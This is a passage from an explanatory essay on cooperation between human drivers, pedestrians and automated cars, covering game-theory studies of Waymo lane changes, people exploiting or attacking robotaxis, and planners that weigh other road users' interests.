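Even these shares of 4% and 11% are less certain than they look, because drivers' choices reveal only part of the payoffs. In the formula for the advantage of cooperating, R and T appear only as a difference. Take a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, T = 2, S = −1 and P = 0, and subtract 3 from both R and T. The model predicts the same behaviour, but mutual cooperation is now worth −2 and mutual defection 0, so there is no longer a dilemma. Driving data alone cannot show which version is right. The researchers' method penalises large weights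 to keep the estimates from drifting too far, but the penalty isn't based on what drivers want. The shares therefore depend partly on how the researchers fitted the model. The data are more informative about greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), because those differences affect choices.

The model also predicted individual events only moderately well. It got the total number of cooperative choices almost exactly right, but the accuracy figures for events not used to fit it imply that it predicted the right combination of choices about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common combination.

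### Which lane changes got into the data

Chung and colleagues present their study as a contribution to method and warn against drawing conclusions from the Waymo data, which contain inaccuracies. Several of them had tested the data in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025). They filmed driverless robotaxis in the Phoenix area from a helicopter in January 2023 and compared the cars' movements with those in the dataset. The dataset contained too few short gaps and too little abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths each track afterward, using later frames as well as earlier ones. This matters because Chung and colleagues use peak accelerations to sort cooperators from defectors.

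The comparison included only 13 robotaxi lane changes from Phoenix, and it could not separate the effect of smoothing from differences between cities or improvements in the cars. The dataset's driving scenes date from before 2021, so they show an old version of Waymo's driving. Other work on the same recordings has the same problems, including *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which measured how closely people cut in front of automated cars.

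The clips are not a random sample of traffic either. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, explain that Waymo searched a far larger body of recordings for interesting moments, including lane changes, close encounters and strong accelerations, so the clips are probably more eventful than an ordinary drive. But the lane-change study includes only manoeuvres that succeeded, so it misses drivers who close the gap to keep someone out, which may be the clearest case of refusing to cooperate. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

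### Does cooperation spread?

Chung and colleagues then simulated what might happen if drivers learned from experience. They placed 400 cars on a grid, each of which always cooperated or always defected. At the start, 51% of the automated cars and 42% of the human-driven ones cooperated, as in the data. In each round, the cars played one of the recorded lane changes with their neighbours, once in each role. Each car then compared its earnings with those of a random neighbour of its own type. The more that neighbour had earned, the more likely the car was to copy it.

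After 200 rounds, cooperation had risen whether automated cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of traffic, and it rose most at 50%. Automated cars had little effect when they made up only 20% of traffic and the cars kept the same neighbours throughout. The data had no payoffs for encounters between two automated cars, so the researchers guessed them by assuming that a Waymo would treat another Waymo as it treats a person.

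The learning rule is harder to accept. A driver on a real road can't see how much a stranger gained from a lane change, and automated cars don't copy their neighbours, because their manufacturers decide how they drive. Repetition here also doesn't mean that two drivers meet again and return favours. Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens (*Traffic Games*, 2016) left such reciprocity out of their freeway simulation because the same two drivers rarely meet in a second lane change.

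The team's later paper, *Evolution of Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Radvand and Talebpour, 2026), gives another reason for doubt. When the researchers ran the simulation with only human drivers, almost all the drivers ended up cooperating. If the payoffs and the learning rule were right, real drivers should have reached that point long ago, but only 42% cooperated in the data. The researchers concluded that the model is wrong to treat drivers' choices as independent, because shared customs link them.

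They represented that link with the mathematics of quantum entanglement, without supposing that anything quantum happens on the road. A number between 0 and 1 blends R with P and S with T, leaving the payoffs unchanged at 0 and swapping them completely at 1. A value of 0.52 reproduced the 42%. But simulated cooperation fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the number rose, so some value would have matched almost any rate. The match is therefore weak evidence that custom is the explanation, and the original payoffs may be wrong instead.

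The new model also gives a different forecast from the 2025 simulation, in which human cooperation rose at every share of automated cars. In the new model, human drivers became markedly less cooperative when half the cars were automated and nearly always cooperated, but more cooperative when the automated cars mostly defected. The direction of the effect therefore depends on assumptions that can only be checked by observing real drivers.

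### If dilemmas are rare

If the low rates are roughly right, most lane changes would be matters of coordination, in which each driver mainly needs to know what the other is about to do. An automated car would then help most by being predictable, signaling early and keeping a steady speed, and generosity would matter less. But events without a dilemma also include some like the one in the payoff table, where both drivers do better if neither cooperates, and others where their interests conflict.

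Even a small share of lane changes can add up to many dilemmas. If each of Waymo's half a million or so weekly rides included just two lane changes in front of a human driver, the study's rates would imply about 34,000 dilemmas a week for the Waymos and 170,000 for the drivers behind them. Waymo, a single company, would decide all 34,000 through its software.

Payoffs for two cars also leave out the effects on other drivers. In Tanimoto and colleagues' simulation, the harm from a lane change spreads as other cars brake and change lanes in response. A lane change can suit both drivers involved and still slow twenty cars behind them, so dilemmas can be rare between pairs of drivers even when there is a serious one for traffic as a whole.

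Lane changes may be a poor guide to other encounters between drivers. Chicken games were rare in lane changes, but drivers who meet on a narrow lane face one almost every time. At a junction without traffic lights, a priority rule may decide who goes first. Abramson, Semeshenko and Iglesias (2013), in *Cooperation and Defection at the Crossroads*, simulated a junction where the car from the right goes first and some drivers ignore the rule, and found that obeying it was the best strategy.

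## Do people take advantage of automated cars?

Automated cars follow traffic rules more strictly than most human drivers, and they brake for people who break those rules. Other road users can learn this and take advantage of it. They might step into the road, cut in or push ahead more often than they would with a human driver, which would delay the automated car's passengers.

### A car that always stops

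The best-known version of this worry concerns pedestrians. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analysed crossing the road as a game of chicken. Millard-Ball notes in a summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that people on foot today mostly let cars go first, even where the law gives pedestrians priority. A crash would hurt them much more than it would hurt the driver, who for all they know is drunk or looking elsewhere.

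Suppose a pedestrian reaches a crossing without lights as a car carrying one passenger approaches. The table gives illustrative losses in seconds, with the pedestrian's first, so lower numbers are better.

| Chicken game | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | 5, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, 5 | Collision |

If the car is certain to stop, only the first column matters, and stepping out is better. With a human driver, the second column matters too. Suppose a pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and expects to lose 10 seconds by waiting. Stepping out is then better only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 100,000. If 1 human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If 1 automated car in a million fails to stop,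 the expected loss is one second, so the pedestrian goes.

The pedestrian in this example only needs to be confident that the car will brake, and need not bear it any ill will. Millard-Ball adds that the car must be able to detect the pedestrian in time to stop. He compares the ride to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. He expected the delays to encourage walking and cycling in dense city centres. Cities could respond by removing crossings, fencing off pavements and fining jaywalkers, or they could give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge.

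The delay can still be a net benefit to society. If 20 people step out during one trip, the passenger loses 100 seconds but the pedestrians save 200. At a marked crossing, the pedestrians also have the right of way, which drivers now often ignore. The balance gets worse when people cross in a steady stream and the car can't move, or when a full bus is waiting behind it.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, without anyone needing to exploit the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars struggled with the growing crowds and traffic, and that by the end of the fireworks they had stopped in traffic lanes and were blocking key streets (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. Waymo replied that it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

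### What holds pedestrians back

The argument holds only if pedestrians trust the car a great deal. If a pedestrian counts a collision as the loss of 40 years of life, or about 1.26 billion seconds, then stepping out to save 10 seconds makes sense only if the risk of a collision is below about 1 in 126 million. Few people calculate like this, most collisions are not fatal, and a pedestrian can take one step and check that the car is slowing. But people who fear a malfunction still have good reason to wait, even if malfunctions are rare.

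Many people say they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing in front of it. This was the most common answer, given by 41%, in a survey of 153 people reported in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025). That share fell to 30% when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians.

Other results conflict, and *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two of them. In an Australian online survey, 493 people said they were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. But in a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles, 60 participants hesitated longer before crossing in front of an automated car. They also accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while human-driven cars approached in the far lane. An automated car that gives way can therefore lead a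 pedestrian into the path of another car.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a real vehicle that didn't always give way. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. When the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, the vehicle went at either full or half speed, selected at random with odds that depended on the distance. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts. This figure is weak evidence of which side had the advantage, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss.

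The vehicle travelled at only 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match. Soni and Fox estimated from the choices made that the volunteers treated a conflict as no worse than losing about three seconds, so they were probably avoiding the discomfort of getting too close rather than an injury. The three emergency stops are more revealing, because the volunteers involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested whether the person on board, who could cut the power, would react. They said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Millard-Ball predicted this behaviour, but there were only three cases.

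To take advantage of automated cars, pedestrians also need to know which cars will stop. Millard-Ball raised this caveat himself, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, because automated cars will share the streets with human drivers for a long time. Waiting remains sensible while mistaking a human-driven car for an automated one could be fatal. The law restrains pedestrians less, since stepping onto a marked crossing is usually legal and police have little reason to pursue someone who crosses elsewhere and delays a robotaxi by five seconds.

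### Games with a cooperative machine

Laboratory games can separate the wish to exploit a machine from the belief that it is safer. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played for small sums against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. They knew which they were facing, and most played a single round, so they had no reputation to protect. In the first set of experiments, the researchers described the AI as being developed to reason much as people do. It copied the choices that human players had made.

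The researchers tested two explanations for why people might cooperate less with machines. People might expect a machine to be selfish, or they might take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate. A trust game separates the two. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain taking everything.

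| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken game | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from another person. In the chicken game, 67% expected a person to cooperate and 70% expected an AI to. A player earned 100 points by pushing ahead of someone who gave way, 20 by giving way to someone who pushed ahead, 70 if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If the other player gives way seven times in ten, pushing ahead earns 70 points on average and giving way earns 55. Pushing ahead therefore earned more on average against either kind of partner, but people were more willing to do it to an AI.

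The stag hunt helped rule out a desire to outscore the AI as a motive. A player who defected against a cooperative partner got 50 points and left the partner with nothing, when both could have had 100. Few people gave up 50 points to outscore an AI, and the difference between AI and human partners was not statistically significant.

The last experiment used a new game in which a player could repay an act of pure kindness or exploit it for twice the money. When the partner had been kind, 43% of players repaid a person and 22% repaid an AI. Players who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person. This may matter on the road, because Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and angry looks help keep drivers considerate, and a robotaxi cannot give anyone an angry look.

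The evidence of exploitation is strongest for the second player in the trust game. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction, and would have fallen just short in a two-sided test. When the researchers repeated the trust and chicken games with other descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but cooperation in the chicken game rose. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. Chicken is the game most like meeting a car on a narrow road, so the result most relevant to traffic is in doubt.

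No particular person lost money when a player exploited the AI. In some of the repeat experiments, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still took advantage of it in the trust game. An empty robotaxi is similar because only its company loses. A car carrying a passenger is different, and Karpus and colleagues say researchers still need to test cases in which a machine's loss clearly harms someone.

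The pattern may also depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. As second players in the trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 66% with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a person. The Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person, while the Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

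The researchers had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans, so they had not set out to find this result. However, a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. The difference between countries was clear in the trust game but uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants came from online work sites and may not represent either country's drivers.

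### How large is the effect among drivers?

*To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026) combined 24 articles, with 5,778 participants, on how people drive around automated cars. People drove less cooperatively with automated cars than with human-driven ones (Hedges' g = −0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals, with a small correction for small samples, so zero would mean no difference.

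The effect is real but small. Suppose drivers leave a human-driven car an average gap of 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of half a second. An effect of 0.19 standard deviations would shorten the average gap by about a tenth of a second, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h. If half of all drivers let a human-driven car merge, the same effect would mean that about 42 in 100 let an automated car merge (confidence interval 38 to 47). On the same scale, the difference in the chicken game of Karpus and colleagues is about 0.35, and the difference for second players in the trust game is about 1.1.

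If drivers are less considerate to automated cars on average, that could reflect very different patterns. Most drivers might treat automated cars slightly less considerately than other cars, or most might treat them the same while a few treat them much worse. A company planning its cars' behaviour would need to know which, because the second pattern could leave most trips undisturbed but seriously disrupt a few.

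More recent studies found more cooperation, while the method of collecting data made no significant difference. Perhaps people are getting used to automated cars, or the cars in later studies drove better, but publication year alone isn't enough to tell which. If familiarity explains the trend, the early worry about widespread bullying will look exaggerated, but familiarity could also teach people how much they can take advantage of the cars.

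### Cutting in front of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* is the largest study of exploitation in real traffic. It uses the same public Waymo recordings as the lane-change study by Chung and colleagues, and covers 706 cases where a human driver moved in front of a Waymo and 3,172 where one moved in front of another human-driven car nearby. The researchers measured the gap between the entering car's rear bumper and the front of the car behind it at the moment of entry.

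| Gap at entry | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo left a median gap about 2 metres shorter, but they were less likely to cut in extremely close. The difference in gaps is modest by the usual measures. If you picked one event from each group at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time.

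Cars entering in front of the Waymo were also travelling faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h against 37.7 km/h. Among cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed doesn't explain the difference.

However, most of these gaps were not shrinking. The entering car was faster than the Waymo by a median of 6.9 km/h, or 1.9 metres per second. At constant speeds, a gap of 7.58 metres would grow to about 9.5 metres in one second. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the researchers could not calculate a time to collision because the car behind wasn't closing in. The paper attributes this to the Waymo being at least as fast as the entering car, but a faster Waymo would have been closing the gap. The paper also treats the larger speed difference as a sign of a more aggressive approach, but a driver who enters ahead of a slower car and pulls away is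 usually making a considerate lane change.

The reported minimum distances also cast doubt on the measurements. The paper defines minimum distance as the smallest separation between bumpers during the whole lane change. That should include the moment of entry, so the median minimum cannot exceed the median gap at entry. But the reported minimum is larger than that gap, at 12.10 metres for the Waymo cases and 13.21 metres for the others. Measuring one distance between bumpers and the other between the centres of the cars would explain much of the discrepancy, since a car is four to five metres long. The 2-metre difference is uncertain until someone resolves this discrepancy.

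The lane changes are also surprisingly short. Their median is 0.6 seconds, just above the half-second minimum for detection, while those in the study by Chung and colleagues took several seconds on average. Part of the difference is that the cut-in study starts timing when the car crosses into the new lane, but some of the events may be brief sideways drifts. As in that earlier study, a person may have been driving some of the Waymos. The cut-in study's researchers also note that the Waymo tends to leave a large space ahead, which may make close entries easier.

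### Taking advantage or judging the risk?

The cut-in study offers two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers might deliberately take room from a car they know will give way, or they might sense that it will brake reliably and judge a smaller gap to be safe. Both can lead to the same manoeuvre, but only the first is a refusal to cooperate. The second is like merging closer in front of an alert professional driver than in front of a learner, which doesn't exploit the professional.

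The difference depends partly on how much the manoeuvre slows the car behind. In the two seconds after the entry, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. A passenger would barely notice the extra 1 km/h. This is more consistent with drivers judging risk reasonably than with bullying, although medians don't show what the worst drivers did.

In a field test in the Netherlands, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*) varied whether a test car appeared to be self-driving while keeping its driving as similar as possible. Eighteen people drove their own cars on a quiet road near the test car, which the same professional driver drove throughout. In half of the conditions, the test car had a fake sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low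 so that his hands were hard to see. As the test car approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it.

Participants chose significantly smaller gaps when they thought the car drove itself. They also left less room after overtaking it, and those who had received positive information about the car left even less. Soni and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of potential exploitation. Risk judgement explains the effect of positive information at least as well, since people have reason to leave less room around a car they have been told is safe. Choosing a small gap also carried no risk, because participants only lowered a hand and never pulled out.

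Other small field tests suggest that drivers' beliefs about automated cars affect their behaviour more than the automation itself does. Soni and colleagues describe a Chinese test with ten drivers in which people who believed in automated cars followed them more closely, sceptics kept further back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. Karpus and colleagues avoided the problem of differing beliefs because their AI cooperated as often as a person and players expected it to. Their experiments show that some people will exploit a machine for money rather than to avoid risk. The driving studies found smaller gaps around automated cars but rarely established why.

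### Can drivers tell which cars drive themselves?

Drivers can treat automated cars differently only if they recognise them, by appearance or by how they move. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) tested both in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted only larger gaps in front of assertive automated cars when they could recognise them as automated. Recognising an automated car can therefore make drivers more careful as well as less careful.

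*Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) used the results from the same 114 drivers and reviewed earlier evidence. Several studies of the Waymo recordings have produced conflicting results. One found that people followed the automated cars at shorter time intervals, while another found that they kept larger distances. A third found that human drivers at traffic lights stopped 1.73 metres behind a Waymo but 2.77 metres behind another human-driven car. Stopping closer to a stationary car doesn't disadvantage its passengers, so it is weak evidence that drivers exploit automated cars.

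*Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) reports a test on real roads in which passengers could tell from the ride whether a person or software was driving. Other drivers see much less and have only seconds to decide, so the result doesn't show that they could tell too.

Once drivers notice a difference, their responses vary. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a merging study that marked vehicles by colour. Of 13 participants, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge first, and seven said they became more cautious. One participant called the automated cars aggressive and reckless, which suggests that not everyone saw them as easy to exploit.

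How the car drives may matter more than what people call it. Another simulator study, *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that people were more likely to exploit automated cars that drove conservatively. When the cars drove aggressively, people became more passive but also made riskier manoeuvres. A more assertive car may therefore deter exploitation but reduce safety.

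### Obstruction and attacks

Some people obstruct robotaxis even though it saves them no time. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* reports that police and Waymo link one man in Denver to at least 30 attacks since the service began there in September 2026. He reportedly stopped his car in front of the robotaxis, put traffic cones around them and threw eggs. Activists in San Francisco have disabled cars by putting a single cone on the bonnet, which the software treats as a construction hazard it cannot pass.

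Waymo sought charges in seven of the Denver cases. Prosecutors declined because they saw no lasting damage, though they later began collecting evidence of it and looking for a way to stop the man, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Waymo says cleaning costs between $800 and $2,000 a vehicle, and each car is out of service while it is cleaned. Jeff Hunley, who was riding in one of the cars, felt safe and did not think the man had noticed him. People may feel little guilt about attacking a machine when they don't realise that someone is in it.

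Other riders have been less calm. Doug Fulop stopped using Waymo at night after an attack in January 2026, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. A man punched the car's windows for six minutes and shouted at Fulop and two other passengers for "giving money to a robot". The car would not move with a person so close. Waymo's support staff could not override it and told the passengers to stay inside. The car drove off when the attacker stepped far enough away.

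In May, two men smashed the windscreen of a stationary Waymo while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat, Barmann reports. For about ten minutes, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. The car would not drive at people, which protects pedestrians at a crossing, so the attackers controlled when he could leave. Letting the car push past them would risk injuring them, or a bystander whom the software mistook for an attacker.

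Robotaxis carry cameras, which ought to deter people who worry about being identified. San Francisco police arrested a man in 2025 after four documented incidents of alleged vandalism against Waymos, and prosecutors charged him with a felony. But the recordings help only if the company uses them. Waymo refused to give Watson its video, and the police could not seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. Someone who only cuts off a robotaxi or steps in front of one has even less to fear, because Waymo would have to identify that person just because of a delay of a few seconds.

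Five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open the door. SFist reports that he felt safer than he would have with a human taxi driver, because the cameras were recording and he thought a frightened driver might have made him hand over his wallet. Human taxi drivers face robbery and assault too, and no published count shows whether robotaxi passengers face more danger. Reported attacks are rare compared with the number of Waymo rides, but the Denver case shows that one determined person can disrupt a service many times.

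## How can an automated car decide when to yield?

The men who attacked Sherman Watson's robotaxi could stop it from moving because it would not drive at people. Most decisions about yielding are less clear-cut. A car that needs to merge has to account for whether a driver in the next lane will make room, and its engineers have to decide how much weight to give that driver's time relative to the passenger's.

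Traditional software treats other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting each one's path and planning a route that stays clear of them all. This works well in light traffic. In a dense queue, every predicted gap may be too small, so the car waits far too long, even though many drivers would ease off if they saw it begin to move over. Software that assumes others will always make room merges promptly, but it fails when the other driver is looking at a phone and doesn't slow down. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) cites video research in which automated cars made both mistakes, sometimes failing to yield when they should have and sometimes failing to go when somebody had yielded to them.

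### Planning around other people's reactions

A car's movements change what other drivers do, and Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes this into account. The planner models a human driver as someone who acts to get the best result for themselves. To estimate what drivers want, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain a person's behaviour. The planner predicts how the driver would respond to each action the car might take, then chooses the one with the best predicted result for the car.

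Sadigh and colleagues give the example of a lane change. Software that treats the human-driven car as an obstacle plans to merge behind it, while a planner that models the driver's response merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake.

The planner also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. It reversed slightly at an intersection, which got the human driver to go first, and it blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. Both manoeuvres came from maximising the car's own score, although the first looks polite and the second rude. Predicting people's responses helps a car increase its score, but the car becomes considerate only if its designers include other people's interests in that score.

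The car's prediction of whether another driver will make room can also be wrong. Suppose merging ahead of the other car instead of behind it saves 3 seconds, and the software counts a collision as a loss of a million seconds. If the car commits to the gap at once, merging ahead is worthwhile only when the chance that the other driver won't make room is below about 3 in a million, and nobody can be that sure about a stranger. But if the car can drift towards the line, watch how the other driver responds, and lose only 6 seconds if it has to drop back, trying to merge ahead is worthwhile whenever that chance is below one in three.

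In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) developed a planner that probes in this way. It chose some movements partly to learn about the other driver's style or attention. For example, the car would inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. They report that this worked significantly better than watching passively.

Other drivers may like this approach less. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* tested an adapted version of Sadigh's planner in virtual reality. Ten pairs of people merged with each other and, without being told, with the planner. Eleven of the 400 drives against the planner ended in a collision, compared with 3 of the 400 between two people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants spent more time looking at the automated car, felt safe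 less often, and called some of the automated cars aggressive and reckless. One complained that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The researchers had to retune the planner for their simulator, which may explain some of the awkwardness.

### Putting a number on consideration

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added a weight for other people's interests. They used social value orientation, the same angle that Shirado and colleagues calculated for players of the steering game:

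value of an action = cos(angle) × own gain + sin(angle) × other's gain

Suppose yielding delays me by 2 seconds and saves you 3. My gain is then −2 and yours is 3. If I don't yield, both gains are 0. The table shows what yielding is worth at different angles.

| Angle | Schwarting and colleagues' term | Value of yielding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −3.5 | Go |
| 0° | Egoistic | −2.0 | Go |
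| 30° | (in between) | −0.2 | Go |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.7 | Yield |
| 90° | Altruistic | 3.0 | Yield |

The planner yields when 3 × sin(angle) is greater than 2 × cos(angle). This happens when the tangent of the angle is greater than 2/3, or when the angle is above about 34 degrees. In general, the tangent has to be greater than the time the car loses by yielding divided by the time you save. A planner set to only 12 degrees would yield if that saved you 10 seconds, but the angle would have to be above 63 degrees if it saved you 1 second.

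At 45 degrees, the planner weighs both cars' gains equally, so it yields exactly when doing so reduces their total delay. Above 45 degrees, it sometimes gives up more time than it saves the other car, so a very generous car can make traffic slower.

This version of the formula covers only two road users. If three cars are waiting behind mine and each also loses 2 seconds when I yield, I delay the four of us by a total of 8 seconds to save you 3. A planner set to 45 degrees that counts only your car and mine will still yield. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a gain. Schwarting and colleagues include factors such as comfort, delay and the distance between cars, with weights they estimated from human driving.

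### Guessing how considerate the other driver is

The same formula can help the car predict what people will do. The software works out how a driver would move at each of several angles, then checks which prediction best matches what the driver is doing.

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches at 14 metres per second. An egoistic driver would keep going and cover 14 metres in the next second. A considerate driver might brake to let the automated car turn, covering only 12.5. If the approaching car covers 12.7 metres, and prediction errors follow a normal bell curve and are typically about half a metre, that distance is about 27 times as likely from the considerate driver as from the egoistic one. The automated car still needs enough room to turn safely, but it no longer has to wait for the whole road to clear.

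After estimating the angles, the software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which each driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's. This treats the drivers more equally than Sadigh's model, where the automated car chooses first and the person responds.

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 recorded merges by human drivers on US Highway 101. A model of selfish drivers reacting to each other had 5% less error than software that treated other cars as obstacles. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle brought the reduction to 18%, and updating the angle during the merge brought it to 25%. These figures are for squared error, so a 25% reduction is a fall of only about 13% in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

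In one merge, the driver in the main lane first scored as egoistic and left too little room. A few seconds later the driver dropped back and scored as more prosocial, then closed the gap after the merge and scored as egoistic again. People's regard for strangers rarely changes twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe the manoeuvre better than the person. As in the lane-change study, braking for a queue ahead would look the same as making room. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, though a driver whose lane is about to end has little choice but to push in.

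A moderately accurate prediction can still be useful if the car keeps checking it. The car's own angle is a different problem because it has no correct value to discover. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set it, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge.

### How people respond to different policies

Slowing down is the obvious way for a car to show that it is giving way. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested this signal in a simulator with 19 young people recruited at a Dutch university, who turned left across the path of an approaching automated car. The car had priority and appeared 80 metres away, either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from the intersection. It either kept a constant speed or changed speed during the next two seconds. The table gives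 the measured effects as probabilities for a driver who would turn first half the time if the car kept its speed.

| What the automated car did | Chance that the driver turned first |
|---|---|
| Sped up for two seconds | 31% |
| Sped up for one second, then slowed back | 47% (no clear effect) |
| Kept its speed | 50% |
| Slowed for one second, then sped back up | 62% |
| Slowed for two seconds | 82% |

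Participants could press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. They pressed it overwhelmingly for the long slowdown, and mostly when they had decided to wait. A driver who has already decided to let the car pass gains nothing from its slow approach to the intersection.

The brief slowdown made the other driver more likely to turn and delayed the automated car by only about a quarter of a second. But it also gave the other driver a quarter of a second more to turn, and in this experiment a gap that much longer would have raised the chance of turning by about as much as the slowdown did. The drivers may have responded to the extra time without seeing the slowdown as an invitation. If time were the whole explanation, though, the brief burst of speed should have discouraged turning about as much as the slowdown encouraged it, and it barely did.

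A brief slowdown could also mislead people. Participants who turned first took about 0.6 seconds on average to decide, and the car began to speed up again 1.25 seconds after they first saw it. A driver who read the slowdown as giving way could start turning just before the car accelerated towards them.

Broaddus and colleagues compared three complete policies. One type of automated car always yielded, another never did, and a third used a model trained on how people behave towards each other at an intersection. Fifty drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and met these cars at a four-way intersection with yield signs. The researchers matched each car's speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time. The table gives the share of encounters in which the person went first, calculated from the trial counts in the paper.

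| Type of automated car | Person had priority | Automated car had priority | Priority unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| Responds to the driver | 69% | 45% | 60% |
| Never yields | 5% | 4% | 6% |

When priority was unclear, the car that always yielded still went first in about a quarter of encounters, presumably after both it and the other driver had hesitated. The responsive car came closest to following the priority rule, although it also went first in about three in ten of the encounters where the other driver had priority.

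Broaddus and colleagues also modelled how hard people braked or accelerated, based on both cars' movements over the previous three seconds. In one scenario, people braked near cars that always yielded or that responded to them, but accelerated when the car never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. In the scenario with unclear priority, people facing a car that always yielded sped up early, braked and waited, then sped up again. These patterns come from comparing a few of the fitted models and are only suggestive. Still, they show that a car can be predictable without being considerate, since the car that never yielded was easy to predict but took the other driver's turn almost every time.

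### Caution on real streets

Waymo began making its cars more assertive in 2025, reasoning that other drivers can more easily predict a car that drives more like they do. But a more assertive car leaves less room for its own mistakes. Drivers leave smaller gaps in front of Waymos than in front of other cars, and if this is a form of exploitation, greater assertiveness may discourage it.

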